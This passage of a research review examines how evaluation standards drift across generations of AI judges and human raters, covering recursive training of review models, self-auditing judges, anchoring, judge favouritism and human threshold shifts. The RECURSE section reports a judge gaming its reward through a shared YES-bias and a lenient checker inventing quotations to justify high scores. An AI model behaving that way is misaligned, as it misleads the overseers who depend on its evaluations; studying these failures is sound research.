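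This suggests that developers can't rely on mixing official reviews into the data to protect a standard. Even when two-thirds of the reviews were official, the share of 3s fell by more than half. The experiment doesn't explain why a small share of AI reviews had as much effect as a large one. The reported margins of error come from generating reviews three times, not from repeating the training, so the difference between the 33% and 100% versions may be due to chance.

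Part of the narrowing may come from the sampling temperature. Ho and colleagues report generating reviews at a temperature of 0.6, and temperatures below 1 make likely words even more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a paper a 50% chance of a 6, a 30% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 3. At a temperature of 0.6, these chances become 61%, 26% and 13%. If M₁ wrote the training reviews at this setting, M₂ learned from a narrower spread of ratings than M₁'s original probabilities would give. In iterated learning terms, such a chain lies somewhere between sampling a standard and picking the most likely one.

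Model ratings of weak papers became more lenient as synthetic exposure increased. Where official reviewers had given a 3, the share of model ratings that were 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%, and the share that were also 3 fell from 36.0% to 21.8%. A narrower range of ratings alone doesn't necessarily mean a different standard, because a reviewer could give fewer very low and very high ratings and still pass the same papers.

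There are two possible explanations. M₂ may still recognise weak papers but have a lower threshold for passing them. Or it may have become worse at telling weak papers from average ones, and fall back on the most common rating. The repetitive criticism in the video example fits the second explanation better, but it is only one example. The difference matters because a developer can correct a lower threshold by raising the pass mark, but changing the pass mark would not make the model better at telling papers apart. Having the models rank pairs of papers would help to show which explanation is right, since a change in threshold alone would not change the rankings.

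Ordinary accuracy measures barely changed. The average distance between a model's rating and the mean official rating rose from 1.146 with no synthetic reviews to 1.152 with only synthetic ones. The share of ratings that matched at least one official reviewer fell from 74.6% to 72.5%. A rating near the middle of the scale is rarely far from the mean, so a developer who tracked only the average distance would not notice that 3s had become almost half as common.

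### A second step and a partial repair

Ho and colleagues then trained a third generation in two lines, one descended from the M₂ trained on no synthetic reviews and the other from the M₂ trained on a 33% share. Each of these two M₂s wrote the synthetic reviews for its successors, and the team trained the successors at the same four shares as before.

When the new training set contained only official reviews, the two lines wrote about equally varied reviews of the same paper, so one round of official reviews was enough to remove this effect of the earlier exposure. When the new set contained synthetic reviews, the line with earlier exposure wrote more uniform reviews than the other, so the effect can build up over two steps. The distance between its reviews of the same paper was 3.0% lower at a synthetic share of 33%, 5.1% lower at 66% and 7.9% lower at 100%. Its ratings also clustered more,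 particularly around 6.

The team also tried to repair the 100% version of M₂ without retraining it, using a technique called activation steering. They took 500 papers from outside the test set, each with one official review and one by M₂, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each review. They subtracted the average activity for M₂'s reviews from the average for the official ones, then added a quarter of this difference to the model's last layer while it wrote new reviews.

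Steering with the 500 reference reviews raised the match with official ratings from 72.5% to 73.4%, recovering a little less than half of the drop from the 0% version. Entropy regained only about an eighth of what it had lost. Reviews of the same paper became even more alike, with the distance between them falling from 0.142 to 0.132.

The experiment covers two recursive steps, one family of models and one kind of review. Ho and colleagues caution that their similarity measures may reflect style more than substance, that official ratings contain disagreements and errors, and that more varied reviews are not necessarily better. They do not think this kind of collapse is inevitable. Unlike the models in Guo and colleagues' ten-generation study, each M₂ started with M₁'s weights in addition to training on its reviews.

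### A judge that learns from its own audits

Training a judge on its own judgments can also improve it, at least for a time. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained judges that check an answer against a rubric and give a reasoned YES or NO for each criterion. The judge writes eight evaluations of each answer. A copy of the same model, the checker, audits the reasoning in each evaluation and scores it. Training makes the higher-scoring evaluations more likely, with no human labels used in the reward. After every training step, the checker receives the judge's new weights.

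In an initial design, the checker also answered YES or NO for each criterion, and the reward was the share of YES answers. This created a shortcut. Because the judge and the checker have the same weights, training that makes the judge more likely to write YES has the same effect on the checker, and each extra YES from the checker raises the reward. Liu and colleagues describe the checker's score as

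S = aU + bB + ε,

where U is the true quality of the judge's reasoning, B is the model's general tendency to write YES, and ε is noise. The constants a and b determine how much quality and tendency contribute. Training can raise the score through either. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 and the share of YES verdicts from 73.0% to 79.1%, but the judge's accuracy hardly moved, from 72.9% to 73.0%.

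Liu and colleagues solved this by separating the two output formats. The judge still answers YES or NO, but the checker now gives the whole evaluation a single score from 0 to 4, so writing YES more often no longer raises the reward directly. With this change, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%, while the share of YES verdicts fell slightly. They don't claim that separate formats rule out every shortcut.

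On a set of difficult criteria, accuracy improved by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.2 points for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 3.9 points for the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Training Qwen3.6-27B on preference labels from the improved judge also raised its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 80.9% to 81.5%. Labels from the same judge before it was trained lowered the score to 79.0%.

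### Knowing when to stop

The results for Qwen3.5-9B show that the improvement did not last. Liu and colleagues use the measure V to decide when to stop training. The values of V here are calculated from their rounded figures.

| | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker's average error (scale of 0 to 4) | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
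| V | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Judge's accuracy on all criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Judge's accuracy on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

The judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria kept rising after step 130, so a developer who watched only that figure would have kept training. But the checker was getting worse, and so was the judge on other tasks. Late in training, the checker became lenient and gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or a 4. It occasionally invented quotations to justify a high score.

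The stopping measure combines the quality of the judge with that of the checker:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3.

A is the judge's accuracy, and e is the checker's average error divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The checker's part counts double because training uses the difference between the scores of two evaluations of the same answer, and the error in that difference can be as large as the errors in both scores combined. At step 130, A is 0.737 and e is about 0.26, which gives a V of 0.74. By step 200, A has risen by 0.02, but e has risen to 0.33, and V has fallen to 0.70. Choosing by accuracy on the difficult criteria alone would have led to step 180, where the judge beat its untrained version on only two of four outside benchmarks, compared with all four at step 130.

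Both A and e require correct labels to compare against. A model drafted these labels for about 250 criteria across 100 prompts, and people verified them. The reward cannot replace the labels because it comes from the checker, and a checker that has become lenient gives high scores. The developer keeps the labels out of the reward and uses them to choose which version of the judge to keep. This makes them similar to the fixed filter in the ten-generation study, except that they are applied once, at the end. Liu and colleagues note that repeated checks against the same 100 prompts could also overfit the stopping point to those prompts.

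Using the untrained model as a permanent checker kept the checker from drifting but did not solve the problem. The judge trained on its scores peaked at only 62.7% accuracy on difficult criteria, and its accuracy on medical answers fell from 82.5% to 76.0% by the end of training.

### Why judges need replacing

A developer could avoid chains of evaluators by training one judge and keeping it forever, but that judge would become outdated as the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. The judges saw a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model and had to pick the correct one regardless of their order.

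The team trained three base models in three ways each on the weaker group's solutions, which produced nine judges. All nine were less accurate on the stronger group's solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The untrained base models also did worse on the stronger group's solutions, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, probably because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, so ageing can't explain the whole drop.

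The gain from retraining is a better measure of ageing. On the stronger group's solutions, new judges trained on that group's work were more accurate than old judges trained on the weaker group's in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the weaker group's solutions, the new judges were at most slightly less accurate than the old ones, with differences ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

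The older judges were worse at applying the standard to new material, but the standard itself did not change, because mathematics determines which solution is correct. Their weaker performance gives developers a reason to keep training new judges. Known answers can supply the training labels in mathematics, but reviewing a paper has no answer key, and the cheapest labels for a new judge come from an existing one.

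### When a judge sees an earlier score

Even without training, an earlier judgment can affect a later one if the later judge sees it. For example, a system that revises an answer several times may leave the previous score in the text that the judge reads. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They attempted 192,000 evaluations, of which 185,271 gave valid scores.

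Eight models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance threshold. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose this score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier one. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The test used only 20 texts and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other texts or newer models.

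Sometimes the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its value. On one piece of creative writing, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The attempt number may have contributed, since it appeared alongside the score. On a summary, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the extra information did not reduce the drop, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

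Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers then attached a false label to each of the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of them (10.2%). On this task a warning did help, and average accuracy stayed at 74.4% with or without the false label.

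Anchoring pulls new verdicts towards old ones, which can slow drift but also preserves the old judge's mistakes. If a new judge has already seen the old scores, its agreement with them does not independently confirm them. People are also prone to anchoring, so human raters who see an AI's verdict first may be pulled towards it.

### Leniency and favouritism

If a chain of judges tends towards their shared prior, it matters whether AI judges lean in the same direction.

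On some tasks, AI judges are too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software on a person's behalf. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a similar "agreeableness bias", in which AI judges are good at accepting correct answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones. Standard voting among several judges did not eliminate the bias because the judges shared it.

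In other settings, AI judges are stricter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which AI essay graders gave lower scores than people did and penalised small errors that people discounted. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve models graded each other's answers, and the models that received higher scores tended to give lower ones (correlation −0.685). If this pattern holds more widely, moving to a more capable judge could make a standard stricter even if the previous judge was lenient. These biases therefore don't imply a single direction of drift, and developers would have to measure it for each task.

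Judges built on the same model make largely the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that the correlation between judges' errors in single-model juries was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Different models also share some mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites findings that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even when they come from different companies.

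Judges also tend to favour models related to them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate student models on each set of answers. The three original models then acted as judges and compared the students.

The team's leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. In an invented example, GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 28.7% with one type of student model and 37.1% with another. For GPT-4o and LLaMA, it was close to zero, which could mean that neither judge favoured its own student or that the two judges have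 similar preferences. The bias grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model, and was strongest on subjective questions.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge each other's answers and their own. The models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than the other judges did. The team then trained a correction that pulls each judge's scores towards the group's consensus, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Opposing biases can therefore partly cancel out. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, such as favouring long answers, the consensus will contain it and their method may reinforce it.

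Favouritism could become self-confirming across generations of evaluators. If a developer trains both a new model and a new judge on the current judge's output, the new judge may rate the new model highly because they share preferences. Its verdicts would then carry those preferences into the next round of training.

### Which results show drift?

Of these studies, only the one by Ho and colleagues follows judgments from one trained evaluator to the next and compares the results on a fixed set of papers. It shows an unintended change over generations, and the second step shows that the change can build up. Whether this is strictly a drift in standards depends on whether M₂ applies a lower standard to weak papers or can no longer identify them.

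Liu and colleagues studied a single training run, but its 200 steps can be treated as 200 very short evaluator generations, since the checker receives the judge's new weights after each step. On that view, the checker's growing leniency late in the run looks like drift, while its invented quotations are evaluator errors. The run also shows that training a judge on its own judgments can improve it before doing harm.

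The remaining results show biases that could contribute to drift. The ageing judges lost accuracy against a fixed standard, and the anchored judges did not learn from the scores they saw. The studies of leniency and favouritism measured judges at one point in time. To find out whether such a bias grows, researchers would have to train several generations of judges on the biased verdicts and test each generation on the same human-labelled items.

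## Do human raters move their threshold when flaws become rare?

Developers train models to avoid what raters penalise, so raters find fewer clear flaws in each better model. A rater who checked an early chatbot might have found a false statement in every second answer. A few versions later, she might find one in every twentieth answer, with most of the rest adequate or better. If her idea of a flaw depends on the other answers she sees, it can change even though her guidelines stay the same and no AI system has influenced her.

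Psychologists have studied how people judge coloured dots, faces, blood cells and airport luggage when the things they are looking for become rare. Under some conditions, people start to see flaws in items they used to pass, while under others they overlook flaws they used to catch.

### When blue dots become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, half of the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum. In one group, that share then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there from trial 351 to trial 1,000. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way throughout.

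The researchers named the effect prevalence-induced concept change. A category widens when clear instances of it become rare. They tested it in seven studies.

| What changed | Participants | Trials | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots became rare | 21 | 1,000 | Widened |
| The same, after a warning that they would | 39 | 1,000 | Widened |
| The same, with an instruction to be consistent, with or without a bonus | 91 | 800 | Widened |
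| Blue dots became rare suddenly or gradually | 37 | 800 | Widened about equally |
| Blue dots became common | 22 | 1,000 | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces became rare | 48 | 800 | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals became rare | 84 | 240 | Widened |

In the third study, the researchers told some students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. Others also heard that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the effect measured 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The effect was about a third smaller with the bonus than with no instruction, but it did not disappear, and the instruction alone did not help. A small chance of $10 is a weak incentive, so a stronger one might do more.

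The last study comes closest to the work of people who rate AI outputs, because participants read short texts and applied a standard that no instrument can measure. They played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected proposals for experiments, which earlier raters had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. After the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, participants rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start.

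### Which thresholds should move?

Levari and colleagues do not regard every such change as a fault. When yellow bananas are scarce, a shopper should start to count speckled ones as ripe, since ripeness can reasonably be judged against the other fruit in the shop. But a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime becomes scarce, and a radiologist should not start to see tumours in healthy tissue just because few patients have them.

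Ratings of AI outputs include both kinds of concept. Users may reasonably expect more from a "helpful" answer once most answers are good. But whether an answer contains a false statement or instructions for making a weapon does not depend on the quality of the other answers. A rating form that covers both may therefore need a fixed threshold for some questions and not for others.

The researchers point out that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue or whether a borderline proposal is acceptable. A participant who rejects the itching study late in the session may well stand by that decision. By the definitions used here, the change is therefore drift in the standard, not evaluator error.

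### Missing what is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists seem to have the opposite problem. When weapons or tumours are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In laboratory searches, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% when experimenters changed only how often the target appeared.

To find out what causes the extra misses, researchers use signal detection theory, which separates two properties of a judge. Discrimination is how well the judge can tell flawed items from sound ones. The threshold is how much evidence the judge needs before reporting a flaw. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H (the share of flawed items that the judge flags) and the false alarm rate F (the share of sound items that the judge flags):

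discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A judge with a c of zero leans neither way. A positive c means the judge is lenient, or reluctant to report flaws, while a negative c means the judge is strict and reports them readily.

Suppose a rater's hit rate falls from 80% to 65% while her false alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%. She can still tell good from bad about as well as before, since d′ was 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and is now 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67. Her hit rate fell because her threshold moved from 0 to 0.45, which means she now needs more evidence before she calls something a flaw.

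People usually raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare than when about half the trials contained one. Discrimination differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The true shift in threshold may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

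A rater who is reluctant to flag flaws may still be careful. The following table uses invented numbers for three raters who are almost equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. Each checks 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed.

| Threshold c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flaws missed | Sound outputs flagged | Total errors | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 90% | 35% | 10 | 665 | 675 | 755 |
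| 0 | 80% | 20% | 20 | 380 | 400 | 460 |
| 0.45 | 65% | 10% | 35 | 190 | 225 | 255 |

The reluctant rater makes the fewest errors because sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1. If half the outputs were flawed, she would make 450 errors and the neutral rater 400. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore become more reluctant as flaws become rarer. But being right as often as possible is a poor goal when a missed flaw does much more harm than a false alarm, as it does in most safety checks.

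The strict rater in the first row shows how concept change can hide progress. Suppose she started with a neutral threshold and a model that got half of its 2,000 outputs wrong. She would have flagged 1,000 outputs. With the new model, flawed outputs fall by 90%, but her flags fall by only about 25%, to 755. Her employer might conclude that the new model was hardly better.

### Why feedback changes the direction

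Whether people become stricter or more lenient depends largely on feedback. In experiments with the blue and purple dots, people who got no feedback tended to widen their concept of blue, but people who were told after every dot whether they were right narrowed it.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested whether the same holds for a medical task and for experts. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells whose presence is often a sign of leukaemia. The participants were 25 novices, who first had a short training session, and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. They looked at images of single cells for two seconds each and decided whether each was a blast cell. Each participant judged 360 images with feedback after each answer and 360 without, in random order. In each set, half of the first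 120 images showed blast cells, but only 20% of the remaining 240 did. Nobody told the participants these percentages.

With feedback, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report blast cells once the cells were rare. Experts shifted less, but even those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year shifted significantly, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500.

Without feedback, the threshold hardly moved.

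| Group | Threshold c with 50% blast cells, no feedback | Threshold c with 20% blast cells, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, before any feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices, after the set with feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Experts, before any feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Experts, after the set with feedback | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Three of the four thresholds fell slightly, in the direction of concept change, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The differences between the rows are much larger than these changes. Novices who had just finished the set with feedback, in which blast cells were rare at the end, kept their high threshold even though half of the next 120 images showed blast cells. The experts were reluctant to identify blast cells from the beginning, perhaps because these cells are rare in their daily work.

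Lyu and colleagues suggest that people use feedback to balance their two kinds of error. In the invented example, 380 of the neutral rater's 400 errors are false alarms. If someone corrected every error, nearly all the corrections would be for flagging something sound, and she would probably start to flag less. Without corrections, she knows only that she keeps answering "no flaw". She may conclude that flaws are rare, or start to suspect that she is missing some.

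Knowing the base rate (how common the target is) can have the same effect as feedback. In earlier experiments with blood cells, participants who learned before each block how many blast cells to expect became reluctant to identify cells as blasts when the number was low, even without feedback. This may explain why radiologists miss rare cancers in practice, since they know that most patients are healthy even though they seldom get immediate feedback.

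The effect of feedback can outlast the session. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed more than 300,000 judgments of skin lesions by 803 users of a labelling app. A block of 80 images with feedback and few melanomas made people less willing to report cancer in the next block, whatever that block contained. A block with feedback and many melanomas made them more willing. Blocks without feedback did not reliably affect the next block. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and did not depend significantly on the time between blocks, which could be several days.

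Feedback is therefore not a simple cure for a moving threshold. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, adds the practical objection that nobody would need a human screener if somebody already knew whether each decision was right. Similarly, developers can correct raters of AI outputs only on items with known answers, so those items have a disproportionate influence.

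### What might cause concept change?

One explanation is range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, with outputs spread evenly within each half of the scale, and a rater gives position and rank equal weight. An output of quality 0.6 has a position of 0.6. If half of the outputs fall in the lower half, it also ranks above 60% of them, so the rater perceives its quality as 0.6. If only 6% fall in the lower half, it ranks above just 25% of them, and the rater perceives its quality as 0.42. With a pass mark of 0.5, the same output now fails, although the rater has not consciously changed anything.

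In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, Levari (2022) tested this account by extending the range of the rare category while making it rarer. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that this reduced or eliminated the effect. In the example, a few extremely bad outputs would extend the bottom of the scale, so a middling output would sit higher on it, which would partly offset its lost rank.

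Another explanation is carry-over from one trial to the next. The previous item and the rater's judgment of it both influence the current judgment, even when the mix never changes. For instance, a middling answer may look worse straight after an excellent one, which would happen more often as excellent answers become more common. Researchers modelled this carry-over in people who saw a steady mix, and could use it to predict how large the concept change would be when the mix shifted. The two explanations may be compatible, since carry-over could be how people keep track of rank.

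The items themselves may also come to look different. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people rated how similar colours were, without having to name them. Their ratings changed when 90% of the colours came from one category, which a moving threshold alone would not explain.

### How reliable is the effect?

The colour experiment has replicated several times, but results for other judgements are mixed. Devine and colleagues (2022) asked 419 young women to judge whether computer-generated bodies were overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women called more of the ambiguous ones overweight. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, reran the study with 201 women and found no significant effect, though the result was in the same direction.

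The failed replication is weak evidence against concept change because both studies had the same design flaw. The researchers drew the line between "thin" and "overweight" at a body mass index of about 20, but the effect was strongest between about 23 and 32. Once thin bodies made up 94% of the images, participants saw hardly any bodies in that range. The original study had enough participants to detect the effect anyway, but the replication may not have.

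Some people are less susceptible to this effect than others. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite earlier work in which some people, particularly older adults, did not show it. In experiments, young men shifted their judgments of body size when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. Albrecht and Spektor take such differences as a sign that the effect may depend on what people have already learned about a category.

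They also tested whether a simple AI model would show the same effect. They trained a long short-term memory network, which reads items in order and keeps a memory of recent ones, to sort numbers into two categories. Both categories were equally common in the first 500 training examples, but one made up only about 10% of the next 500. When tested on a sequence in which that category was rare, the network recognised only 61% of the rare items and practically all of the common ones. Concept change would have produced the opposite pattern, with common items being put in the rare category. Other network sizes and training settings gave similar results.

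Albrecht and Spektor explain that a model trained to make few errors will lean towards the common category. For the same reason, a rater who is reluctant to flag flaws makes fewer errors when flaws are rare. The network received no feedback during the test, but it had learned from correct labels, so it may be more like people who had feedback than people who had none. Although the network was far simpler than a language model, the result suggests that a classifier trained on data with few flaws could share the human tendency to miss rare ones.

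### More raters, same misses

Labelling companies often ask several people to judge each item and take the majority answer. This works well when the raters' errors are independent, but a shift in threshold affects all of them in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the majority answer changes when blast cells are rare.

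They first reanalysed an experiment in which students knew how common blast cells would be. When only 10% of the images showed one, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and groups of seven missed even more. The reason is simple. If each rater is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is higher than p only when p is above one half. With seven independent raters who each miss 35% of flaws, the majority misses 20%. If each of them misses 60%, the majority misses 71%. Adding raters therefore reduces misses only as long as each rater catches more than half of the flaws.

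The team then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, the app from Wolfe's study. Users competed for small cash prizes by classifying blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback only on those. The rest stood in for images that a company would want labelled, and 20% of them showed blast cells for all users. Among the feedback images, the share of blast cells was 20% for some users and 50% for others. Half of the users answered yes or no, and the other half gave a probability.

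When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells among the other images, with false alarms at 10% to 15%. When half of the feedback images showed blast cells, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much more balanced. The images they had to label were the same in both conditions. A developer can thus move raters' thresholds without changing the guidelines or the outputs, and could also do so by accident when updating the set of test items.

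The researchers next tried to correct the labels after the fact. They adjusted each probability p to a new value f with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where the known answers determine α and β. With invented values of 1 for both, a probability of 35% becomes 59%, and the image changes from "no blast cell" to "blast cell".

Correcting each user's probabilities separately raised individuals' miss rate to 58% in the group with few blast cells in its feedback. Epping and colleagues note that each user saw too few images with known answers for a stable correction. The researchers then averaged nine users' corrected probabilities for each image, but these averages were still too low. For example, roughly three-quarters of the images with an average of about 29% to 43% showed blast cells. Applying the formula again to the averages reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with a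 false alarm rate of about 3%.

The labels' bias carried over to image classifiers trained on them. When raters gave yes-or-no answers and had few blast cells in their feedback, their majority labels missed 28% of the blast cells, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%. This is how a shift in human thresholds reaches the next generation of evaluators. The experiment covers one medical task and two feedback mixes, so the effect sizes may not apply elsewhere.

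### What this means for people who rate AI outputs

None of these experiments tested how people rate AI outputs as the share of flawed ones falls, so any conclusion about such raters is an inference. The results suggest that the direction of drift depends on how a developer organises the rating work.

Raters who judge a loosely defined quality such as tone or helpfulness, without feedback and without knowing how good the model is, are most like the people who judged dots and research proposals. They may become stricter as the model improves. The rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena would fit this pattern, since visitors got no feedback and the site's models were improving, but it would also fit if visitors were inspecting answers more carefully. Raters who look for specific faults, and who get feedback or know that faults are rare, are more like radiologists. They may become more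 lenient and miss more of the few faults that remain. This second effect has stronger evidence and is more dangerous in safety work.

The two effects could develop differently over generations. If raters become stricter, developers will train the next model to avoid borderline outputs too. Clear flaws then become even rarer, and the raters' threshold may move again. If raters become more lenient, training won't penalize the flaws they miss. Those flaws may then become more common, which could make raters more willing to report them. No experiment has followed either process over several rounds.

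Pass/fail labels and absolute scores are more vulnerable to a shifting threshold than pairwise comparisons, because a rater who picks the better of two answers does not need a pass mark. Pairwise comparisons are still affected if the mix of outputs also changes how similar two answers seem, as it did with colours.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to mark annoying uses of a phrase that AI systems overuse. Most of the second batch came from papers written in 2026, but the team kept some examples from 2019 so that the share of annoying uses would not shift the annotators' threshold, citing Levari and colleagues. The team did not test whether this worked.

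A developer could do the same by mixing outputs from older models into each rater's queue to keep the share of clear flaws constant from one model to the next. This would cost money because raters would spend some of their time on outputs that nobody needs rated. For items with feedback, Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets. One measures how well raters perform and has the same share of flaws as the real outputs. The other is for feedback and can contain more flaws if missing one has serious consequences. Testing agencies also use statistics to monitor how severely each rater scores. Such checks would show that a threshold has moved, but not whether it should have, since raters also refine their criteria as they see more outputs.

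## Do human raters adopt the AI's idea of quality?

In the experiments on dots, research proposals and blood cells, people's thresholds moved even though nobody suggested answers to them. People who rate AI outputs may also see an AI system's verdict, critique or summary, which can affect their labels in three ways.

A rater may accept an AI verdict that she would not have reached alone. This affects only that label, and it stops when the developer hides the AI's suggestions. Her own standard may also change. She may judge later items differently, even without help, or start to value different qualities, for example by giving more weight to detail and less to brevity. She takes these changes with her to the next model, and to any items the developer asks her to label unaided as a check.

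### Accepting a suggested verdict

To save time, developers often have an AI system label items first and then pay people to correct the labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and controlled which ones were wrong. They measured undercorrection (the share of wrong figures a worker accepted) and overcorrection (the share of correct figures a worker rejected).

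Undercorrection depended on the kind of mistake. Workers accepted 18% of the figures with a typing error and about 23% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but 69% of those that broke one of the rules in the instructions. Difficult rules also led to overcorrection. To recognise that one suggestion was correct, workers had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and 79% got it wrong. Ratings of AI outputs often depend on interpreting a rule, and these workers were least reliable when they had to do that.

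The researchers also randomly varied three features of the task. For half of the workers, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no difference to how workers handled the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already had firm beliefs about AI or checked each suggestion separately. Some may not have noticed the early mistakes.

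A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect either. But when workers had to type in the correct value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer. This small extra effort shifted their threshold for rejecting, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, while accuracy stayed about the same (68% with the extra step and 66% without).

About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who distrusted AI rejected more correct suggestions but missed fewer wrong ones, and were more accurate overall. This advantage may depend on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, which favors suspicious raters. As an invented example, suppose a suspicious rater misses 25% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of correct ones, while a trusting rater misses 40% and rejects 10%. With four wrong suggestions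 out of seven, the suspicious rater is right 77% of the time and the trusting one 73%. If only 5% of suggestions are wrong, the suspicious rater is right 80% of the time and the trusting one 89%.

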